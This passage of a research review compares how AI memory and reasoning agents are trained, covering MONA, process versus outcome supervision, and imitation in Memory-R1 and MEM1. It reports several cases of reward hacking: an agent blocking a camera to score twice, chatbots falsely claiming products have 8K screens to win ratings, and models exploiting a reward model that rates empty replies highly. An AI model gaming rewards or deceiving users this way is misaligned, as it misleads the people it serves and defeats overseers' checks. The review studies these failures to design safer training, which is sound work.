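Training a writer only with a frozen reader prevents the two from learning a private code together, but the writer can still exploit whatever the reader already responds to. Early in ordinary training, the agent's hack worked nearly as well when a frozen model made the decisions. Later the agent found a better version that depended on its own trained decisions and worked less well with the frozen model.

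Memory systems that score notes with a frozen answerer, such as Memory-R1, have the same structure, though the writer has less room to steer the reader when the questions are factual. The loan experiment shows that a short horizon and a frozen reader don't make this kind of reward as safe as a forecast.

Developers could test for tricks that work on only one model by giving the same notes to a different model. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the notes exploit peculiarities of the first model. This test would not detect a flawed answer key or rating, which would reward the same mistakes whichever model read the notes.

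If a memory writer trained with a frozen answerer performs well, that doesn't mean an overseer's forecasts would have taught it equally well.

### Learned approval in the camera game

The camera game's perfect approval came from a complete solution of the game, and no one has such a solution for real work. In March 2026, Heath tested approval learned from examples, using simple statistical classifiers that evaluated each move based on the time, position and action. The best run used a horizon of one step and a classifier built from 512 examples.

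Heath compared this run with results that Farquhar and colleagues had released for their own agents:

| Result | Ordinary training, released runs | MONA with perfect approval, released runs | MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Played as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Failed the task | 0.7% | 0.1% | Not reported |

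The first two columns confirm what the original data contain, but they don't come from new full-scale training. No one appears to have fully replicated the coding or loan experiments since.

Short training may explain some or all of the 88-percentage-point gap between the last two columns, which compare perfect approval with learned approval. Heath's agent, which used learned approval, trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. A game lasts up to 50 moves, so if each training step is one move, Heath's agent had the equivalent of about 31 full-length games. A new agent might play badly after so little practice even with perfect approval.

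Heath's agent averaged −0.363 on the intended score, which fits this explanation. An agent that wanders until time runs out loses 0.50 points, so Heath's agent seems to have spent most games failing to get any box into the hole. But weak approval could produce the same result, because a poor classifier would not guide the agent to where it should go.

To separate the effect of undertraining from that of learned approval, one would train agents with perfect and learned approval for the same number of steps, then continue until neither group improved. If perfect approval also produced about 12% intended play after 1,536 steps, undertraining would explain the early gap. If the gap remained after a million steps, learned approval would be responsible for most of it. The 99.9% figure can't be compared with the short run because it comes from training about 650 times as long.

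The absence of hacking is just as hard to interpret, because blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes takes more skill than pushing in one, which this agent rarely managed. Heath acknowledges that longer training might lead to better play or more hacking. Most of the runs also used a single seed, and Heath's training software differed from the original in several ways. Choosing the best of many short runs also increases the risk that the results are due to chance.

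### When forecasts do worse than outcomes

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a large loss from training chatbots on forecasts. The chatbots gave shopping advice to customers who needed a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and only the chatbots could see the product details. During training, a larger language model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations.

One chatbot learned from choices the simulated customer made right after the conversations. These choices were forecasts, since the customer didn't yet know whether the product would be suitable. The other learned from choices the customer made after seeing a simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues then tested the two chatbots with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios.

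| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying a product without the required feature gives a true benefit of −1, and buying nothing gives 0. Buying a suitable product gives up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable option. People using the chatbot trained on immediate feedback therefore did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Initial ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, so they gave hardly any sign of the problem.

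The immediate feedback failed because customers relied on the chatbot for the facts behind their forecasts. The chatbot could improve its rating by falsely claiming that a television had an 8K screen. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not prevent. They argue for fixing it with better oversight rather than by showing overseers the outcome, because their frozen-model experiment shows how outcomes can bring back multi-step hacking.

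The two experiments differ in which signal was unreliable. In the shopping task, the later outcome was accurate and the immediate judgement was easy to manipulate, so training on outcomes did better. In the loan task, the score for the final decision rewarded something the developers didn't want, so training did better when this score wasn't used to train the summary. Neither experiment shows which signal would be less reliable for a memory agent.

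That probably depends on what the overseer can see. If an agent searches hundreds of company files and writes "the supplier accepts returns within 60 days", an overseer who hasn't seen the files is in the same position as the shopper. Giving the overseer access to the agent's sources could reduce this loss without using any reward from later sessions.

Liang and colleagues also got their improvement from simulated outcomes, without waiting for real ones. Their method resembles the fourth way of building approval, where someone else finishes the work. It might recover some of the capability lost by relying on forecasts, but it would give a memory agent an incentive to influence the simulated user.

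### Tasks with loopholes and no lasting memory

The researchers designed the MONA tasks to contain hacks, so the results can't be used to estimate MONA's typical capability cost. In early versions of the coding task, the model rarely tried to cheat, and both methods produced safe agents. Measuring true performance on such a version would show how much MONA reduces capability when there is little hacking to prevent.

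The average effect on performance across a developer's work depends on how common such loopholes are. Suppose that withholding later rewards lowers true performance by 2 percentage points in tasks without a loophole and raises it by 20 points in tasks where ordinary training would exploit one. The losses and gains cancel out if one task in 11 has an exploitable loophole. The coding and loan experiments provide evidence mainly about the size of the gain, and little about the size of the loss or how many tasks have loopholes.

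The models were also small by the standards of late 2026, and the language-model experiments covered only two steps. The researchers tried more realistic settings but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models at the time. Stronger models could exploit loopholes that Gemini 1.5 Flash missed, but they could also give overseers better forecasts.

None of the agents had a memory store that persisted between tasks. The loan summary is the closest equivalent, but the agent never had to find it among hundreds of older notes, update it when circumstances changed, or use it for an unforeseen request. An overseer would find it hardest to predict a note's value in these situations. Approval in the coding and loan tasks required no such prediction, because it depended only on whether the tests were correct and whether the summary mentioned nationality.

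## Process and outcome supervision compared in reasoning and agent tasks

Few researchers have trained agents with MONA, but many have compared process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a solution, with outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the result. Models trained with process supervision have often matched or beaten those trained with outcome supervision. This might suggest that a developer can avoid rewarding memory writes for their later payoff without losing much capability.

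That conclusion holds only if the step feedback also excluded the later payoff, and often it did not. A step label may be based on outcomes, with a step counted as good because attempts that include it usually reach the right answer. Even where people judge each step on its merits, the training algorithm may pass reward from later steps back to earlier ones. MONA uses neither outcome-based step labels nor reward passed back from later steps.

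### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The first broad comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The researchers trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter language model to imitate complete written solutions. They gave another version five worked examples, had it write its own solutions, and trained it on those that ended in the right answer, whether or not the steps were correct. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems a model got wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which people found at least one faulty step.

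| Training and choice among 96 attempts | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Full solutions, most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Full solutions, reward model chooses | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only, reward model chooses | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two versions answered about equally well, and supplying a final answer took only one to four tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But the version trained on answers alone reached correct answers through faulty steps much more often. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. Because the final answer is correct, training on answers alone gives this solution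 full credit.

A reward model scores another model's work. The one in the table was trained on outcomes to predict, after each step, whether the solution will end in the right answer. Uesato and colleagues also built a process reward model, which was trained on human labels to predict whether all the steps so far are correct. Surprisingly, the outcome reward model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time, probably because recognizing a wrong step was easier than working out the answer. The version given only five worked examples had a trace error of 5.5% when trained on the outcome reward model's scores, compared with 12.4% when trained directly on final answers.

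The last experiment was the closest to MONA. In the outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 full solutions to each problem and learned from the one that the outcome reward model scored highest. In the process-based version, it wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the best process score and continued from there. Each step was its own episode, so later results never changed the credit for an earlier step.

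When a reward model chose among 96 answers, the process-based version had a final-answer error rate of 12.9%, against 12.7% for the outcome-based one. When each model gave a single answer, the error rates were 34.4% and 31.2%. Removing credit for later outcomes therefore raised the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points in the first case and perhaps 3.2 in the second. With 1,319 test problems, the 3.2-point gap is a little under two standard errors, so chance could explain it.

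The process reward model learned from 1,560 solutions with human labels, while the outcome reward model learned from about 680,000 solutions that a program could grade. This may have put the process-based version at a disadvantage. But the process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model, so it inherited what that model had learned from results. The human labellers could also see a correct solution.

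### Ranking finished solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more feedback on individual steps. People labelled about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

For each test problem, a fixed model wrote many solutions, a reward model picked one, and the researchers checked the chosen solution's final answer. The process reward model scored each solution by estimating the probability that each step was correct and multiplying the estimates. A single doubtful step could therefore give a solution a low score. For example, a solution with four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.3 would score about 0.2.

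With this process reward model, the system solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a difficult mathematics benchmark. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams newer than GPT-4's training data, the process reward model chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

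These large reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, controlled test. They trained small reward models on the same solutions, with either a label for each step or one label for the whole solution, and used the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels produced better reward models at every amount of data. The trend may also explain why Uesato and colleagues saw no such advantage. They had collected only a little process supervision, which performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

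Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that giving a solution-checking model process feedback improved performance on a mathematics benchmark about as much as using eight times the training compute would. Their estimate excludes human labour, the main expense of collecting step labels.

Lightman and colleagues called their result a negative alignment tax, meaning that a safer method had improved performance instead of lowering it. But they only trained models to judge solutions and did not use the scores to train a model to write better ones, so there was no earlier action that later reward could reinforce. The equivalent for memory would be picking the best of many completed notebooks, which is easier than using an overseer's approval to train an agent to write good notes.

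Outcomes also influenced the labels indirectly. The labellers could see the correct final answer, and the researchers mostly showed them solutions that looked convincing but reached the wrong answer.

### From ranking to training

Choosing from a fixed set of solutions exploits a reward model's mistakes only to a limited extent, but a model trained on the scores can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. This was one of three reasons the Chinese company DeepSeek set process reward models aside while developing its R1 reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), retraining the reward model as new exploits appear takes compute and complicates the process. The other two reasons were that a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and that it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale.

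DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking answers and guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the overhead. Its R1-Zero model, which learned from rule-based checks of its results with no imitation stage, solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. *DeepSeek-R1* presents outcome training as a way to let unconventional strategies emerge, which is similar to the argument from AlphaGo's Move 37.

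The company said its early failure with process reward models does not prove the approach unworkable, and it published no scores from the attempt. Some of its objections apply to memory more than others. Steps are easy to define because each write is a separate action, but they are harder to judge than steps in mathematics, and a learned judge of notes is just as open to reward hacking.

A few months later, in *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) got this kind of training to work, at least for a while. They built a process reward model from the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had released, then used its scores to train three small models without checking any answers.

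Their main change was to the credit rule. Instead of summing a step's score and all later ones, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, they credited each step with the lowest of those scores, and gave no credit to steps after the worst one. In an invented example, a solution has four steps and the third is wrong:

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum rule | Credit under the lowest-score rule | Credit if each step keeps its own score |
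|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Under the sum rule, even the wrong step gets positive credit here, and a model can increase its reward by adding more steps that score well. In the experiments, models began to write preliminary thoughts without solving the problem, and training collapsed at step 25. The lowest-score rule prevented this early collapse. The last column corresponds to MONA, but Cheng and colleagues did not test it.

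They measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Answers only | Step scores only | Step scores, plus answers to a tenth of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores only, Cheng and colleagues give an average of 49.3%, but the five scores they list average 48.3%.)

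Rewarding only the scores for each reasoning step worked about as well as rewarding only final answers, and on one benchmark it reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. This is good evidence that human judgement of steps can replace outcome rewards in mathematics. It does not show how much capability would be lost if earlier steps got no credit for later ones, because in this training they still received credit for later steps' scores.

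Adding answers for a tenth of the problems raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points over step scores alone. This is roughly the accuracy a developer would lose by withholding all results while keeping the same step feedback. However, the runs with some answers also used twice the learning rate, and most of the 5-point gain came from one small competition test.

The step scores also became less reliable during training. Around training step 270, models trained only on these scores began to exploit a flaw in the reward model, which scored empty or irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday" highly. Accuracy fell sharply while the scores rose. The benchmark results come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they don't reflect such a decline. A developer who trains a memory agent on approval would likewise need an independent check to know when to stop.

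### Steps that match a known solution

Another way to judge a step is to compare it with a known good solution. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and rewarded it for the share of its calculations that matched a reference solution. It solved 63.7% of the test problems, compared with 53.8% when the reward depended only on the final answer. Mixing outcome reward into the process reward lowered accuracy to 61.1% when outcomes made up a tenth of the total, 57.4% at half and 49.3% at nine tenths.

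The training combined the matches into one score for the whole solution, so each step also received credit for the others. The reference calculations also lead to the correct answer, so the process reward contained much of the information in the outcome reward.

The reasoning itself did not clearly improve. In a sample of 45 problems, about 10 solutions from the process-trained model were logically well formed, against 18 from the outcome-trained model and 25 from the untrained one. A memory agent that was rewarded for including the right facts might similarly put them in a confusing note.

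Some designs make process reward depend on the outcome. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of logical reasoning, gave 1 point for a right answer with fully correct reasoning and 0.2 for a right answer with faulty reasoning. A wrong answer earned nothing, however good the reasoning.

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, did stop later reward from flowing back. They took a teacher model's solutions to 1,000 difficult problems and split them into steps. At each point, the student model saw the problem and the teacher's earlier steps, reasoned in its own words and then wrote the next step. The reward was:

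reward = 2 × matching characters / (characters in the student's step + characters in the teacher's step)

If the student writes 80 characters, the teacher wrote 120, and 75 match, the reward is 150/200, or 0.75. What happens later in the solution does not change the reward.

On hard mathematics problems, this method beat reinforcement learning from final answers, and training with it first and then on final answers worked best. A weak model may fail every attempt at a hard problem, and then outcome reward gives it nothing to learn from. A memory agent could have the same problem if none of its early notes helped.

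But the teacher was DeepSeek's R1, which had itself learned from outcomes, and the solutions led to correct answers. Outcomes can therefore still influence the student through the teacher, as in imitation training. The student also never had to continue from its own mistakes during this training.

### Turn rewards computed from the result

Developers of tool-using agents often compute the feedback for each step from the final result. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) lists several recent methods that do this. A common method, also used for reasoning models, is to finish the task many times from the same point. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step that led to that point scores 0.75. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) cites seven earlier works that estimate process rewards by such sampling. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation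 Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes other works that train a model to predict the probability of success.

In two methods from 2026, such rewards depend closely on the result. *TreeHCA* (2026) builds a tree of alternative continuations and passes the final rewards back through its branches. *TRACE* (2026) uses a frozen model to measure how much each tool call raises the probability of the correct answer, and rewards the increase. Scoring the travel assistant's note with either method would require the March session or its correct answer, so neither method keeps the later payoff out of training.

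Developers often keep the outcome reward even when a turn has its own reward. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a method called MT-GRPO, which bases an early search's credit on both its own quality and a portion of the final result. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) adds credit based on a simulated user's next reaction and includes a matched agent that learns only from the final result. This comparison isolates the effect of the extra feedback, but it cannot show how much performance would be lost by removing the final result, because both agents receive it.

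According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount γ to 1 by default, so a final reward reaches the first step of an episode undiscounted.

A language model can instead grade each turn directly. Zhang describes one such method, TARL, which improved on strong reinforcement-learning baselines in a benchmark for tool-using agents. Training with this kind of judge could avoid rewarding the later payoff, but only if the judge was not given the task's outcome and later turns' grades were not added to those of earlier turns.

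The gains from outcome-based turn rewards still matter for memory. *TreeHCA*, for example, reports higher overall accuracy than all the methods in its comparison. Such results suggest that assigning credit over long stretches is a bottleneck, and Ngo thought short-sighted training would look more competitive in that case. But the results also show that developers can ease the bottleneck without giving up outcomes, which weakens the case for withholding outcomes on grounds of capability alone.

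### When only visible progress earns credit

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested a case that looks more like memory. Their agent handled simulated retail requests. To exchange an item, for example, it had to look up the customer, retrieve the order and find a replacement before recording the exchange in a database. Successful attempts needed a chain of five to eight tool calls, but in 98% of attempts all the measurable progress came from a single turn, when the agent changed the database. The look-ups resemble memory writes because they make no visible progress themselves but make a later action possible.

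The researchers collected one batch of attempts for each random seed and trained several copies of the agent on it with different reward and credit rules. They then scored each copy on new tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.522 |
| Success or failure only, same credit for every turn | 0.484 |
| Measured progress, same credit for every turn | 0.563 |
| Measured progress, credit only for turns that made it | 0.510 |
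| The same concentrated credit, moved to random turns | 0.513 |

(The last row averages four seeds and the others five.)

Crediting only the turns with visible progress lowered the score by 0.053 compared with crediting every turn, and left the agent slightly worse than before training. Moving the credit to random turns was about as bad. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the harm came from leaving most of the necessary turns without credit, rather than from choosing the wrong turn. In a further test with a smaller model, they credited each turn with the progress that followed it, so look-ups received part of the credit for the later exchange. This did as well as crediting every turn.

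The loss illustrates how per-episode credit could affect memory writes. However, the researchers compared the agents after a single training update, and longer training might have changed the gap. The look-ups also received no approval from an overseer. An overseer could easily see that it makes sense to retrieve an order before exchanging an item, and approving look-ups on that basis might have recovered the loss without crediting them with later reward.

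### Which results bear on withholding

The comparisons differ widely in how much of the payoff they withheld:

| Study | Did outcomes shape the step feedback? | Did later reward flow back? |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, one step per episode | Partly, through the reward model's starting point | No |
| Lightman and colleagues | Partly, through visible answers and the choice of solutions | Does not apply, as no model learned to write solutions |
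| Cheng and colleagues, step scores only | Partly, because labellers had seen the answers | Yes |
| Palandye and colleagues | Yes, through reference solutions | Yes, through one score for the whole solution |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, because a wrong answer earned nothing | Yes, through one score for the whole response |
| Deng and colleagues | Yes, through the teacher | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, visible progress only | Yes, through checks on the database | No |
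| *TreeHCA* | Yes | Yes |

Three of these studies stopped later reward from flowing back to earlier steps, but none of them also kept outcomes entirely out of the step feedback. Uesato and colleagues found little or no loss, Deng and colleagues found a gain, and Zhou and colleagues found a clear loss. The results probably differed because every step in the two mathematics studies had useful feedback of its own, from a reward model or a teacher, while the look-ups in the retail study had none. A memory agent might therefore lose little if an overseer can give each note useful feedback when the agent writes it.

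### How far mathematics resembles memory

Mathematics suits process supervision because someone who knows the subject can usually see a wrong step at once, and a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. Uesato and colleagues therefore expect process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. Labelling still takes care, and they discarded about 20% of their data because labellers disagreed too often or problems were ambiguous.

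Experiments on mathematics problems may also understate the benefit of withholding outcome rewards, because a model cannot change the correct answer to a word problem the way an assistant can influence a user's rating. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that steers users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Separate feedback on each action would not reinforce this habit.

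Judging whether a note is useful is much harder than checking whether a calculation is correct, because a note can be true and clearly written but never help. Lightman and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem early in their labelling, when people built solutions by choosing one acceptable step at a time. The solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which sounded reasonable but made little progress.

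A labeller checking a mathematical solution can read the later steps to see whether an earlier one made progress, but someone approving memory notes may have nothing further to read. Suppose a travel assistant records that the user asked twice about baggage limits. The user may always travel with a bicycle, in which case the note will help with every later booking, or may have forgotten the first answer. An overseer who sees only that session cannot tell which.

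## Memory agents trained on outcomes, compared with imitation and no training

A developer who doesn't trust an overseer's forecasts could have the agent copy a stronger model's notes instead. Several groups have compared memory agents trained by imitation with untrained agents and with agents trained on outcomes. Imitation brought most of the improvement that outcome reward did in Memory-R1, which keeps notes on long conversations, but very little in MEM1, which searches for facts and rewrites its own memory as it goes.

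### How Memory-R1 learns to manage notes

Memory-R1 has a manager that maintains notes and an answerer that uses them to answer questions. As a conversation proceeds, a language model picks out facts worth remembering. The manager receives each new fact along with the most similar existing notes, then chooses whether to add, update or delete a note, or change nothing. If it adds or updates a note, it also writes the text.

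Yan and colleagues train the manager on examples that each combine a turn of dialogue, notes that GPT-4o-mini wrote about the preceding few dozen turns, and a question linked to the current turn. The manager chooses an operation, and the system changes the notes accordingly. The manager receives a reward of 1 if the frozen answerer's reply to the question exactly matches the reference, and 0 otherwise.

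Yan and colleagues tried two algorithms for training on these rewards. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces operations that beat the prediction. GRPO tries several operations on the same example and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the user who adopted Buddy later mentions adopting another dog, Scout, and GRPO samples four responses to that second remark. The question is how many dogs the user has.

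| Manager's response | Notes afterwards | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete Buddy, add Scout | Scout | 1 dog | 0 | −1 |
| No change | Buddy | 1 dog | 0 | −1 |
| Add Scout | Buddy; Scout | 2 dogs | 1 | +1 |
| Update the note | Two dogs, Buddy and Scout | 2 dogs | 1 | +1 |

Training discourages the first two responses and encourages the last two. It favours updating over adding only if the answerer sometimes fails to combine two separate notes. In Yan and colleagues' example, the trained manager writes a single note about both dogs.

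Another example from the paper shows that this reward controls the wording of notes only loosely, because it doesn't penalize a clumsy or slightly false note as long as the answerer still gets the question right. A woman named Joanna, who loves turtles, mentions that she is allergic to them and to cockroaches. The untrained manager deletes three notes, including one about her love of turtles. The trained manager keeps that note and adds the allergy, but another of its notes lists cockroaches among the reptiles and mentions the same allergies twice.

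The answerer learns separately, with the manager fixed. It receives 60 retrieved notes, selects the relevant ones and answers, again for an exact-match reward.

### The LoCoMo benchmark and its scores

Yan and colleagues trained and tested Memory-R1 on LoCoMo, a standard benchmark for conversational memory. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that LoCoMo contains ten dialogues of about 600 turns each, spread over up to 32 sessions. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) counts 1,986 questions, of which 1,540 remain when researchers drop the adversarial ones. An agent usually gets credit on the adversarial questions for replying that it has no information, so an agent that had forgotten everything would do well on them.

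Memory-R1 used 152 of the remaining questions for training, 81 for validation and 1,307 for testing. Yan and colleagues describe this as a 1:1:8 split, so the training questions probably all come from one of the ten dialogues.

Exact match is too strict for comparing systems, because "two dogs" and "2 dogs" count as different answers. Researchers therefore often use F1, which measures how many words two answers share:

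F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's answer. If the reference is "a shell necklace" and the agent replies "she bought a shell necklace in Hawaii", precision is 3/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.6. The shorter reply "a shell necklace" would score 1, although the agent remembered the same fact in both cases. In a more extreme example from *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026), a model was asked how many doctor's appointments a user had in March. It correctly answered two and named both doctors, but scored only 7.7 out of 100 because the reference was just "2".

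*Locomo-Plus* (2026) argues that such scores increasingly measure how well models adapt to the expected style of answer. Memory-R1's exact-match training rewards short answers, so an agent can raise its F1 by learning to be brief, even if its notes get no better.

The third score comes from another language model, the judge, which labels each answer correct or wrong. Yan and colleagues tell it to be generous and accept longer answers that touch on the same topic as the reference answer. The judge recognizes paraphrases, but its scores depend on which model is used. On another benchmark, *Where to Look and What to Use* gives Memory-R1 a score of 45.6 with GPT-4o as judge and 41.2 with GPT-5, while a competing system rises from 68.4 to 69.6. Some reference answers are also wrong. Annotators who audited 314 LoCoMo questions for *LazyMem* (2026) found errors in the reference answers to 19, or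 about 6%.

### How much of the gain imitation recovers

In the imitation version, both parts of Memory-R1 copied GPT-5. Yan and colleagues also tested Mem0, an existing memory system that uses the same four operations but has an untrained model choose among them.

These results allow a simple measure of how well imitation substitutes for outcome reward:

share recovered = (imitation − untrained) / (outcome reward − untrained)

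A share of 100% means imitation did as well as outcome reward, and 0% means it did no better than an untrained model. The last column below compares imitation with GRPO.

| Model and score | Mem0, untrained | Imitation of GPT-5 | PPO | GRPO | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, F1 | 30.4 | 42.8 | 41.1 | 45.0 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judge | 45.7 | 58.8 | 57.5 | 62.7 | 77% |
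| Qwen-2.5-7B, F1 | 30.6 | 39.5 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, judge | 53.3 | 61.1 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 95% |

Imitation recovered most of the gain in every row. It came closer to GRPO with Llama than with Qwen when measured by F1, but closer with Qwen when measured by the judge's labels, where imitation and GRPO were almost level.

Imitation also beat PPO in three of the four rows. PPO and GRPO used the same reward, so the gap between them comes from the algorithm or from chance. With Llama, that gap is larger on both scores than the gap between imitation and GRPO. A developer could therefore lose as much performance by choosing the wrong algorithm as by training without outcome reward.

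Chance alone could explain some of these differences. With 1,307 test questions, the difference between two judge scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points if the answers are independent. GRPO's lead over imitation is then about two standard errors with Llama, and could easily be due to chance with Qwen.

A second table in the same paper gives lower results for GRPO with the same Qwen model, an F1 of 41.3 and a judge score of 57.5. By those figures, imitation would be 3.7 points ahead of GRPO on the judge's labels. The untrained Qwen model has an F1 of 29.4 and a judge score of 58.4 in that table, so outcome reward raised F1 by 12 points without improving judged accuracy. Learning to give shorter answers would produce this pattern. But GRPO also raised the judge score by 17 and 13 points with Qwen models of 3 and 14 billion parameters, so shorter answers can't explain all of the gains.

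Results on multi-hop questions, which require several facts at once, differed between Llama and Qwen. With Llama, GRPO scored an F1 of 35.7 and imitation only 20.8. With Qwen, imitation was slightly ahead, at 24.6 against 23.6. The category appears, from the judge scores, to have only 83 test questions, which is too few to show whether outcomes matter most for multi-hop questions, as one might expect.

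Mem0 is also an imperfect baseline because it differs from Memory-R1 in more than training. Using the untrained version of Memory-R1 instead changes the F1 shares only slightly, to 88% with Llama and 74% with Qwen.

### Better notes or better reading

The comparison with imitation covers both parts of Memory-R1, but withholding the later payoff affects only the manager. The answerer could still learn from its own answers, since those are results of the session in which it reads the notes. Yan and colleagues separated the two parts by training them one at a time, using GRPO and Llama-3.1-8B:

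| Trained on outcomes | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.7 | 47.8 |
| Manager only | 33.1 | 59.9 |
| Answerer only | 37.5 | 52.9 |
| Both | 45.0 | 62.7 |

(When they discuss these results, Yan and colleagues sometimes swap the labels of F1 and BLEU-1, another measure of word overlap. Their tables consistently give F1 as the higher number.)

Training the answerer added more to F1, while training the manager added more to judged accuracy. This again suggests that the answerer learned partly to phrase its answers like the references. Training the manager improved results with the answerer unchanged, so that gain must come from better notes.

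The last two rows come closest to the choice a developer would face. If only the answerer learned from outcomes and the manager was untrained, the system would score 7.5 points lower on F1 and 9.9 points lower with the judge. Training the manager by imitation or approval could recover part of that loss. Yan and colleagues did not test a manager that imitates GPT-5 with an answerer that learns from outcomes, so their results don't show how much imitation would recover.

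One of their results suggests that such a combination could work well. Training the answerer helped more when GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model with no outcome training for this task, managed the notes. F1 rose by 18.2 points instead of 10.8, and the judge score by 15.8 instead of 5.1. A small manager that learned to write such notes by imitation might have a similar effect.

In *Mem-α* (2025), training with outcome reward raised a small model's average score from 0.389 to 0.642 with the same memory structure. This is evidence that an untrained small model manages memory badly, but it does not show whether imitation could have fixed the problem.

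### How MEM1 rewrites its memory

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent whose memory is a single passage of text. At each turn, the agent writes a passage that combines its reasoning with a summary of what it has found, then either searches for more information or answers. When search results arrive, the agent writes a new passage from the old one and the results, and the system deletes the older text.

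Suppose the agent has to find the birthplace of a film's director. The first search gives the director's name, which the agent has to carry into its next passage. If it leaves the name out, it may have to search for it again.

The agent is rewarded only for its final answers, with 1 point for each exact match. PPO treats the whole series of passages as one attempt, so an early passage can earn credit for an answer many turns later. Credit stops when the task ends, so it is per-episode if the task counts as one session. But the agent keeps only the passage and the latest search from turn to turn, so a task also resembles a series of short sessions with cross-episode credit.

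Zhou and colleagues built training tasks by joining two questions, then tested the agent on up to 16 at once. The table gives the average number of exactly correct answers per task:

| Questions in the task | Untrained | Imitation of GPT-4o | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.287 | 0.302 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.709 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.027 | 1.87 |
| 16 | 0.396 | 0.000 | 1.90 |

On single questions, imitation achieved about 13% of the gain from training on outcomes, though its F1 score was lower than the untrained agent's (0.358 against 0.382). On pairs of questions, it achieved about 38% of the gain. On 8 or 16 questions, the imitation agent did far worse than the untrained one.

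That collapse may be due mostly to badly formatted answers rather than poor memory. A task scores zero if the agent misuses the required tags or gives the wrong number of answers, however many of them are right. The imitation agent had trained on tasks with one, two or three questions, so it may have failed to produce a valid list of 16 answers. Still, the agent trained on outcomes had trained only on tasks with two questions and scored much higher, though it answered just 12% of the 16 questions correctly.

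The untrained model is also an imperfect baseline because it had already learned to follow instructions, while the MEM1 agents started from a version of the same model without that training.

### Why imitation did so much worse in MEM1

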